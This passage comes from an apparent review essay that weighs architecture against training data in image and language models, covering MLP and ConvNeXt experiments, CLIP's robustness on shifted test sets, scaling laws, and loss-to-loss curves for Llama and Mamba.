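Tolstikhin and colleagues then applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image and trained a Mixer and a ResNet on the results. The scrambled images contain the same information as the originals, but pixels that were neighbours are generally no longer next to each other. The ResNet's accuracy fell by about 75% and the Mixer's by about 45%. When they shuffled the order of the patches and the pixels within each patch, but moved no pixels between patches, the ResNet again lost much of its accuracy and the Mixer lost none. This is unusually direct evidence that convolution's prior, that neighbouring pixels are related, helps on ordinary photographs and does harm on images where they are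 not.

The Mixer still processes every patch with the same weights. Bachmann and colleagues removed this constraint too, using an MLP that receives the whole image as one long list of numbers. The network has no built-in information about how the pixels are arranged and must learn it from data. Without pretraining, their best MLP scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, while a small ResNet scored 93.2%. After pretraining on 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, a larger MLP reached 94.2%.

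Here too, augmentation mattered more than the number of images. One MLP pretrained on the 12 million images without augmentation scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 75.4% from training on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images with augmentation. With both the 12 million images and augmentation, the same network reached 91.5%.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for a lack of inductive bias, but their ImageNet results support this only in part. Their best pretrained MLP scored 43.3%, while the small ResNet scored 69.7% without pretraining, though it used sharper images. Averaging the MLP's predictions over 100 different crops of each test image raised its score to 51.5%. Because objects in ImageNet are often off-centre, this improvement suggests that the MLP had not fully learned to recognise an object wherever it appears, an ability convolution would have given it from the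 start.

They also worked out how best to divide additional computation between model size and training examples. For an MLP, the ideal number of parameters grew as *C*^0.35 and the ideal number of examples as *C*^0.65, where *C* is the amount of computation. For transformers, both exponents are about 0.5. With 100 times the computation, a developer should therefore give a transformer 10 times as many examples, but an MLP 20 times as many. This difference is one way to measure how much more a model with a weaker prior relies on data.

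### Was convolution the problem?

Two later papers examined whether convolution was the reason convolutional networks had fallen behind. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started with a standard ResNet that scored 76.1% on ImageNet. They first trained it the way others had been training vision transformers, with a different optimiser, heavier augmentation and 300 passes through the data instead of 90. This raised its score to 78.8% without any change to the architecture.

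Then they changed the design one step at a time, copying features of the Swin transformer but not its attention. They used only ImageNet and kept the computation roughly constant. Wider layers that filter each feature separately brought the score to 80.5%. Larger filters, of 7 by 7 pixels instead of 3 by 3, made up for a drop in the score caused by an earlier rearrangement. Removing some of the nonlinear steps and normalisation layers brought the score to 81.4%, slightly above Swin's.

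Of the 5.3 points gained up to then, about half came from the training procedure and half from design choices unrelated to replacing convolution with attention. The finished design, ConvNeXt, is still a convolutional network. The comparison is limited, though, because Swin computes attention within small windows. This restores much of the locality that the original ViT dropped, so the two designs have similar priors.

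Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested a convolutional network at the scale where transformers were expected to win. They pretrained NFNet, a design from about the same time as ViT, on about 4 billion labelled images without changing its architecture. The loss fell in a straight line against computation on a log-log plot, as it does for language models. After fine-tuning, their largest network scored 90.3% on ImageNet, or 90.4% with extra augmentation. Pretraining it took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They estimated that pretraining a vision transformer with a published score of 90.2% would take 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and one with 90.45% would take 280,000.

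This is strong evidence that convolution does not severely limit performance at these scales, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Smith and colleagues did not retrain the transformers, which had been trained on an earlier collection of 3 billion images, and they had optimised NFNet for the chip on which they measured both. A difference of a few tenths of a point either way would therefore mean little.

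Smith and colleagues say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", and that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model. They mean a model that can express enough functions and through which training signals pass without becoming extremely large or small. The plain MLP seems to meet both conditions, yet it did poorly on ImageNet after training on 12 million images. Their claim therefore also requires enough data for the design in question. Four billion labelled images are enough for both convolutional networks and transformers. With only a few thousand labelled images, as in the study of a rare disease, the choice of prior could still matter a great deal.

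### Texture and shape

Two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features of an image. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which features networks use by showing them images whose shape and texture conflict. In one, a computer had redrawn a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. People tend to go by the shape and see a cat. A standard ResNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no cat was among its top three guesses.

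When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same architecture on a stylised version of ImageNet, it learned to rely on shape instead of texture. Stylising an image changes its textures but keeps its outlines, so texture was no longer a good guide to the label. The architecture could therefore represent both solutions, and the data determined which one it learned, even though convolution might seem to favour texture because it works on small areas, where texture is visible.

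When Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position embeddings, so that the transformer had no information about where each patch belonged in the image, accuracy in the five-image test fell only from 64.2% to 61.4%. The overall arrangement of an object seems to add little to what small patches already reveal about the label. A network that ignores shape can therefore do well on ordinary ImageNet, whether or not it uses convolution.

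The experiment with stylised images used only one architecture, so it does not rule out an influence of architecture on the preference. To compare the influences of data and architecture, an experimenter has to vary both, as *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) did with augmentation and architecture. Researchers are still trying to change the preference through architecture. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) applies dilation to the pooling layers of a convolutional network, which keep only the largest value in each small window. Dilation spaces out the points in each window so that the window covers a wider part of the image.

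In their distillation experiments, Touvron and colleagues also measured how often pairs of networks disagreed on ImageNet photographs. A convolutional network and a DeiT transformer had similar error rates, 17.1% and 18.2%, but gave different answers on 13.3% of the images. After the transformer had learned from the convolutional network's answers, they disagreed on 10.2%. The two designs had therefore learned different functions, and changing the labels made those functions more similar. It is unclear how much of the original disagreement was due to architecture, because two transformers with different random seeds would also disagree on some images, and Touvron and colleagues do not report how many.

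Nearly all of these accuracies are for photographs from the same source as the training images. One exception is ObjectNet, whose photographs show everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that larger ResNets and more pretraining images both raised accuracy on ObjectNet. Their best network had the right label among its top five guesses 80.0% of the time, almost 25 percentage points above the previous record. ViT-Huge, trained on the same 300 million images, scored 82.1%. Changing the architecture therefore made much less difference than increasing size and data together, although neither comparison held everything else fixed.

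## From 2020: why some image models hold up on unfamiliar images

A network that scores higher than another on ObjectNet may be better at recognising objects in any photograph, not at coping with odd angles and unusual places in particular. Researchers therefore compare a network's accuracy on unfamiliar images with the accuracy they would expect from its results on ordinary images.

### Accuracy on the line

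This method developed from ImageNetV2, a set of test photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues published in 2019, meant to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. The two sets differ slightly because the crowdsourcing process had changed. People recognise the objects in both about equally well, but networks trained on ImageNet are typically about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*).

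Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many networks by plotting accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones. The points fell close to a line. A better design or training procedure usually raised both accuracies, which moved a network further along the line but not above it.

A network's effective robustness is its height above this line:

ρ(*f*) = *S*(*f*) − β(*O*(*f*))

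*O*(*f*) is the accuracy of network *f* on ordinary images, and *S*(*f*) is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β, fitted to networks trained on ImageNet, gives the typical shifted accuracy for a given ordinary accuracy. If a typical network scores 75% on ImageNet and loses 12 points on ImageNetV2, then β(75) is 63. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, loses only about 6 points. A CLIP network with 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on ImageNetV2 and have an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 points. If the typical drop were still 12 points at 81%, a conventional network with that ImageNet accuracy would also score 69% on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness would be zero.

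Fang and colleagues measured natural shifts with ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and three other test sets: ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, patterns and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard ResNet had misclassified).

### Five explanations for CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. A contrastive loss trains the networks to give each image a vector similar to its own caption's and different from those of other captions. To classify a new image, a user writes a prompt for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the category whose prompt has the vector closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the test's own training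 set.

According to Fang and colleagues, no earlier technique had improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, despite years of research. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so the cause of its robustness was unclear. OpenAI's researchers had already found that the architecture and size of their CLIP networks did not affect robustness. Fang and colleagues examined five remaining explanations: the number of training images, their distribution, training with captions, testing with prompts, and the contrastive loss.

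To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both a label and a caption. Much of ImageNet originally came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they traced the images back to it and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images. For 94% of them, the text contains the name of the correct category.

They then trained the same kind of ResNet on these images, either with the labels or with the captions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

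| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all the images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |

The network trained with captions is less accurate than the one trained with labels on all the images, so comparing those two rows would be misleading. Its ordinary accuracy is between those of the networks trained with labels on 30% and 40% of the images. Its scores on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R are also between theirs, but it does worse than both on sketches and better than both on ObjectNet. Captions therefore gave no general gain in effective robustness. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but did not lift the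 results above the line either.

The first three rows also show why the number of images cannot explain CLIP's robustness. More images from the same source raise accuracy on every test, but the networks stay on one line. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found the same when they trained networks on random subsets of a dataset, probably because a random subset contains the same kinds of image, in the same proportions, as the whole. Adding the rest improves accuracy on photographs, and accuracy on sketches rises with it at much the same rate as before. The extra images would lift a network above the line only if they helped more with the shifted test than with the ordinary one.

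Changing the source of the training images did have an effect. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images not filtered to match ImageNet's categories. A CLIP network trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. The network in the table above that used labels on all the images averaged 22.1% on four of those sets, but its ImageNet score was also higher, at 48.7%. Another network, trained with labels on 60% of ImageNet-Captions, scored higher than the YFCC network on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged only 17.0% on the same four shifted sets.

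Fang and colleagues then almost eliminated language from the YFCC training. They trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, which makes the vectors of two altered copies of the same image similar. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and used the matches, which they found for only 11% of the images, as ordinary labels. After fine-tuning on these labeled images, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, so its effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

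The researchers tested prompts in more than a hundred experiments, using different templates, category names and even random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the network less accurate, and mixing in random answers had the same effect. The figures in the table show how this can happen. Suppose random guesses replaced the answers of the network trained with all the labels on 31% of test images. It would then score about 34% on ImageNet and 7.5% on sketches. The network trained with labels on 40% of the images also scores about 34% on ImageNet, but only 4.7% on sketches. Guessing would therefore seem to add almost 3 points of effective robustness, even though it made the network worse on both tests.

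Finally, networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost exclusively from its training distribution, the remaining candidate.

The evidence against the other four explanations is good, but the networks in these experiments were far less accurate than OpenAI's, and the result may not hold at higher accuracies. "Training distribution" is also a broad term. YFCC differs from ImageNet in its subjects, its styles and how carefully people selected the images, and the experiments do not show which of these differences mattered.

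### Were the test images still unfamiliar?

Sketches are rare in ImageNet but common on the web, so CLIP's training images may have included many of them. If they did, ImageNet-Sketch did not test CLIP on unfamiliar images, and a high score would not show that it generalises out of distribution.

Two of the researchers who later compared language models in *LLMs on the Line* had already studied this question for images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Near-duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch images were far more common there: 3.1% of the sketches had one in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the collection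 and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

They then removed the closest matches and retrained. They started with about 201 million images from LAION, without its internal duplicates, and ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This left the collection no closer to the test than ImageNet was. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the retrained CLIP still had an effective robustness of roughly 31 points.

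Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the procedure deleted a sketch only if it closely resembled one in the test. If the test had a sketch of a dog, the procedure would delete similar sketches of dogs but could keep sketches of other animals and objects, so the network could still learn what sketches look like in general.

In a second experiment, the group removed the style itself. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (mostly sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures) or ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest of the collection and kept only the images classified with high confidence. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using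 the classifiers, they also found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the pruned collections from 2023 were renditions.

CLIP networks were trained on three sets of 57 million images, and each network was tested on five sets of mostly natural images and seven sets of mostly renditions. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
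|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. After Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images of the wrong kind from some of the test sets, the network trained on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the one trained on the random sample. The comparison between the first two rows is especially informative because the two training sets were the same size and shared most of their images. Replacing 13 million images lifted the network above the line by raising its accuracy on renditions by 18 points and its accuracy on natural images by less than half a point.

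The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

That is a fair description of the results on renditions, with two qualifications. First, part of what a network learns from photographs carries over to renditions. The network trained only on natural images still recognised some renditions, and networks that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Second, wide data helped with unfamiliar photographs even when the training set contained almost no drawings. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the network trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as networks trained on all of LAION, and more than networks trained on ImageNet.

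It is less clear whether the gain on ObjectNet counts as OOD generalisation, because LAION probably includes many photographs taken from odd angles. The 2023 experiment deleted only the roughly 266,000 LAION images closest to ObjectNet, and accuracy barely moved, from 44.0% to 43.7%. This rules out close copies as the explanation, but not general familiarity with odd angles, since other such photographs probably remained, just as the sketch style remained after the closest sketches were deleted.

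The two experiments on sketches are consistent with each other if CLIP can combine a familiar object with a familiar style. A network trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats may recognise a sketch of a dog, but a network trained on almost no sketches does much worse. This would still be generalisation, though more limited than the original results suggested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 but did not test it directly.

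The distinction matters for inputs that no one has collected yet, such as images from a new type of medical scanner. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is little evidence that a model will handle such images well. For many practical purposes, though, the distinction does not matter. A developer who wants a network to recognise sketches can include sketches in the training data, and a web-scale collection already has them.

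Similar reasoning may explain a result in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (September 2025), which compares four CLIP networks that it describes as identical in architecture but trained on different collections. All four had failure rates between 6.3% and 9.5% on ImageNet-R, and the paper suggests that handling artistic styles depends little on the training data. But all four collections came from the web and presumably contained plenty of art. As with the gene that everyone shares in Lewontin's example, a comparison cannot reveal the effect of a factor that does not vary. The networks differed more on images with altered colours or brightness, and the paper found that selecting training images carefully helped more than adding more of them.

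### Concepts that are rare in training

An image can also be unfamiliar because its subject is rare, whatever its style. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found networks such as CLIP tend to be more accurate on concepts that appear more often in their pretraining data. We would expect this if accuracy depended on coverage. However, it is weaker evidence than retraining experiments, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. For example, a rare species of bird may look much like a common one.

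Teterwak and colleagues studied fine-tuning CLIP to handle a new kind of image. In the standard test, developers fine-tune a network on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, then test it on a kind they left out, such as sketches. Methods for this task had improved greatly, but they had also begun using CLIP as their starting point, so the improvement might have come from CLIP's pretraining.

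To find out, Teterwak and colleagues took CLIP before any fine-tuning and measured how similar its vector for each test image was to its vector for the correct label. They discarded images with very low similarity, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high similarity, which often had the answer written in them. They divided the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned images and called the second group DomainBed-OOP, for "out-of-pretraining". The table gives average accuracy over five datasets.

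| Network | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the tested kind of image | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse on both groups of images. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, scored about 6 points below the last row on the well-aligned images and about 19 points below it on the poorly aligned ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on what CLIP already learned and fail to learn new features that generalise.

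The "out-of-pretraining" group consists of images that CLIP handled badly, for whatever reason, so it is unsurprising that networks built on CLIP did worse on them. These images often showed the object small or among other things. Despite the group's name, they or similar images may well have been in CLIP's training data. CLIPood also gained 9 points over unmodified CLIP on this group and less than 6 on the other, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it learned nothing new.

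The result is clearer on one of the five datasets, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras. CLIPood scored 19.9% on the poorly aligned photographs, but accuracy was 83.2% when fine-tuning included photographs from the tested cameras. The architecture could therefore learn to recognise these animals, but hundreds of millions of web images and photographs from other wildlife cameras were not an adequate substitute for examples from the tested cameras.

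### Architecture and training procedure

Fang and colleagues' conclusion that other factors matter little has drawn objections. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied how to train a robust network when data are scarce. They assembled images of 100 ImageNet categories from four sources and trained more than 25 networks on various combinations.

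Their results suggest that the source of the training images matters. A ResNet trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs scored 95.6% on ordinary photographs of the 100 categories and averaged 50.5% on four shifted sets. The same design trained on about as many images from the mixed sources did worse on the ordinary photographs, at 90.8%, but better on the shifted sets, averaging 65.5%. The comparison is imperfect because only about a tenth of the ImageNet photographs show the tested categories. With 2.4 million mixed-source images, the ResNet averaged 70.2% on the shifted sets, comparable to a CLIP ResNet trained on 400 million images.

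But Feuer and colleagues also found large differences between architectures. Trained on the 1.2 million mixed images, a small vision transformer averaged 46.4% on the shifted sets, 19 points below the ResNet. These are plain accuracies, not measures of effective robustness, and the transformer was also 8.5 points worse on ordinary photographs. At least part of the gap could therefore come from the transformer's greater need for data, which would lower its accuracy on both kinds of images without reducing its effective robustness.

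A second comparison is harder to explain this way. Feuer and colleagues compared VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, with VOLO, a transformer with a modified form of attention. Both were trained only on ImageNet. Averaged over three sets of categories, VOLO scored 55.0% on sketches and VGG-16 scored 25.1%. Feuer and colleagues say the gain was out of proportion to the difference in ordinary accuracy. They also say the straight line no longer holds for all networks and shifts, even among networks with the same pretraining data. If so, a better design can sometimes lift a network above the line without new images. But these were published networks with different training procedures, so the comparison does not show that architecture alone made the difference.

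The line also does not fit the results on ImageNet-A. Its creators chose photographs that a particular ResNet had misclassified, so networks that are about as accurate as that ResNet, or less accurate, score close to zero. Scores then rise steeply for more accurate networks. Fang and colleagues left this test out of some of their plots for that reason.

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of architecture by training 49 designs on ImageNet with nearly the same settings. They concluded that convolutional networks handle "natural noise" better than transformers do. But two of the four tests behind this conclusion use computer-made changes such as blur. On ImageNet-A, which consists of real photographs, a Swin transformer did best.

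Training every design with the same settings can also favour one of them. With Tang and colleagues' common settings, ViT-Base scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 30.0 on ImageNet-C, a test that uses computer-altered images. A ResNet-50 scored 76.3% and 41.4. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-Base with settings developed for transformers, it scored 75.1% and 41.5. This eliminated the ResNet's advantage on altered images and most of its advantage on ordinary ones.

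The effect of more data also depended on the architecture. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.1% to 8.1%, and ViT-Base's from 3.8% to 23.1%.

*CLIMP* (2026) makes a stronger claim for architecture. It replaces the transformers in CLIP with Mamba, a state-space model, and trains on 12 million captioned images. The better of two versions averaged 35.2% on five shifted test sets, 2 points above the best transformer. On one of the five, ImageNet-O, both versions beat a transformer CLIP trained on 167 times as many images, scoring 48.1% and 49.8% against 42.3%. The paper calls this result "direct evidence" that architecture can outweigh the amount of data.

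ImageNet-O is an unusual basis for that claim because it tests whether a network notices that an image belongs to none of the categories it knows. Tang and colleagues therefore score it with a measure of detection instead of accuracy. The 2-point average advantage is more relevant to the other shifts, but it is small, and because it is a difference in plain accuracy, some of it may come from better recognition of ordinary images. A larger collection with much the same mix of images is also not expected to raise effective robustness. Comparing the influence of architecture with that of data would require changing the kinds of image in the training set, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions.

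The training procedure can matter even when the architecture and the images stay the same. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raises its accuracy there, but Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that penalizing complex functions during fine-tuning reduces this problem. Two CLIP networks fine-tuned with the penalty did better on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets than the same networks fine-tuned without it.

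The paper also averaged CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, in different proportions, which trades some accuracy on ImageNet for accuracy on shifted images. Across the full range of proportions, the networks trained with the penalty had the better combination of the two. The penalty, a soft bias in Wilson's sense, helped the networks make better use of what CLIP had already learned from its web images. The experiment does not show whether the penalty would help a network that had never been trained on sketches.

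## From 2020: what data and architecture each change in language models

The CLIP experiments compared networks by accuracy, a coarse measure. Researchers can measure language models more finely by calculating their loss on any text, including test questions that the models answer no better than chance.

### Size, shape and scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When a model had plenty of data and training time, its loss followed a simple formula:

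L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions, and N₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. A similar formula, with an exponent of 0.095, described how the loss fell with more text when text was scarce. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws.

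The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues compared a transformer with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers to one with only 6 layers but vectors of 4,288 numbers. Both had between 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their losses were within 3% of each other. By the formula above, about 1.5 times as many parameters would be enough to make up a 3% difference in loss.

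They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on. This loss fell along with the loss on the Reddit-linked pages and stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Neither the model's depth nor the length of its training visibly affected this relationship. The result resembles the straight line that researchers later found for image networks, but these models were all transformers trained on one collection of text, so it could not show what a very different architecture or dataset would do.

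Later work corrected the scaling laws' advice on how to divide additional computation between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of it for larger models, so that ten times the computation would mean a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, a parameter count that left some out and an unsuitable setting at the start of training.

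### What a better architecture saves

Shape is only a small part of architecture. Before transformers, the usual language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where there was more preceding text to use.

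Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of this weakness by training both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. By contrast, refinements to the transformer since 2017, such as new ways to encode positions, reduced computation by about the same proportion at every size tested, and the total reduction was small.

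Gundlach and colleagues then extended the fitted curves to the amounts of computation that developers used in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, a modern training method needs 3,360 times less computation than an LSTM for the same result. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, Hoffmann's balance of model and data for 3.7, and the other changes for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers used logarithms to measure each one's share of the gain, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72%.

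This estimate depends heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of the paper, objects that the paper extrapolates from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an analysis of 230 published models, had put the transformer's saving at only about seven times, or 20% of all algorithmic gains on a logarithmic scale. But if the advantage does grow with scale, no single figure can describe it.

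Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found similar differences among ten newer designs. They trained more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved the most with added computation, although other designs did better at some sizes. When Performer, which approximates attention to save computation, more than tripled in size, its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16, while a standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. Small trials can therefore overstate how well a design will do at larger sizes.

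### Betker's claim

Savings in computation do not show how a model behaves once it has reached a given loss. James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, had trained many generative models when he wrote the blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (June 2023). He wrote that, given the same dataset, enough parameters and enough training, nearly every model "converges to the same point". He reported, for example, that large convolutional image generators produced the same images as transformers. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

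The post contains no measurements, but there is a good mathematical reason to expect such convergence on familiar inputs. Suppose a question occurs many times in the training text, followed by "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average loss of −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*) on the answer. This loss is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.76 when *q* is 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 when *q* is 0.7. Any model with enough parameters and training should therefore approach 70%, whatever its architecture.

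When a question is unlike anything in the training text, the model's answer depends on its inductive bias. Betker's claim is therefore more plausible for inputs that resemble the training data than for unfamiliar ones. Real models also finish training well above the lowest possible loss, and how close they get depends partly on their architecture.

### One loss against another

*LLMs on the Line*, the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that plots each model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another, is the most direct test of Betker's claim for language models. They found that the points generally follow a curve called a shifted power law:

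L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on two datasets, such as a collection of web text and a set of test questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses such a model could reach on them if its size and its training on text of the same kind were unlimited. The researchers estimated E_x and E_y from how loss fell as computation increased. They then fitted K and κ, which determine how steep and how bent the curve is.

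As an example with invented constants, suppose that K is 1, κ is 2, E_x is 2 and E_y is 3 for models trained on dataset A. After 8 billion tokens, a transformer has a loss of 3.0 on web text, so its loss on the questions is (3.0 − 2)² + 3 = 4.0. A state-space model learns faster and reaches 2.8 on web text after the same training, which gives it a loss of 3.64 on the questions. The change of architecture only moved the model along the curve, because the transformer also has a loss of 3.64 on the questions once further training lowers its web-text loss to 2.8.

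Suppose that training on dataset B raises E_y to 3.8 and leaves the other constants unchanged, which shifts the whole curve up. A model with a loss of 2.8 on web text then has a loss of 4.44 on the questions instead of 3.64. To bring its loss on the questions down to 4.0, the model would have to lower its web-text loss to 2.45, and no amount of training would bring its loss on the questions below 3.8.

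Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They trained other sizes of the Llama and Mamba models described earlier and added published models. For the test questions, they measured the loss only on the correct answer. They then changed one factor at a time.

| Factor | What they compared | Effect on the curve |
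|---|---|---|
| Training text | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile without its copyrighted parts | Large |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama or GPT (transformers) and Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | None visible |
| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | None visible |
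| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, its schedule and weight decay | None visible |

Even removing duplicates from The Pile, a mix of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources, moved the curve slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise developers to choose training text for the behaviour they want and architecture for efficiency.

The table shows how the choice of text affected results on individual tests. It gives the losses of the two main models after about 8 billion tokens, so lower is better. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Easy of school science questions. HellaSwag has questions about how an everyday scene continues, and PIQA has questions about practical household tasks.

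| Training text | Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 4.51 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages, led to much lower losses on the exam and science questions. C4, which contains more ordinary web text, led to the lowest losses on everyday scenes and household tasks. The models trained on C4 and on The Pile had nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text, between 3.29 and 3.32, and nearly the same average loss on the questions. But The Pile models did better on MMLU and the C4 models did better on PIQA, so an average can hide large effects of the data.

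An average can also hide an effect of architecture. When Mamba and Llama had trained on FineWeb-Edu and had the same loss on it, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower. The difference between training on The Pile and training on C4 was smaller, about 0.3 for either model on the same test. In a smaller pair of models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss was 0.36 lower. The effect of architecture was usually small in this experiment, but Betker's "nothing else" would require it to be zero.

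### Models that leave the curve

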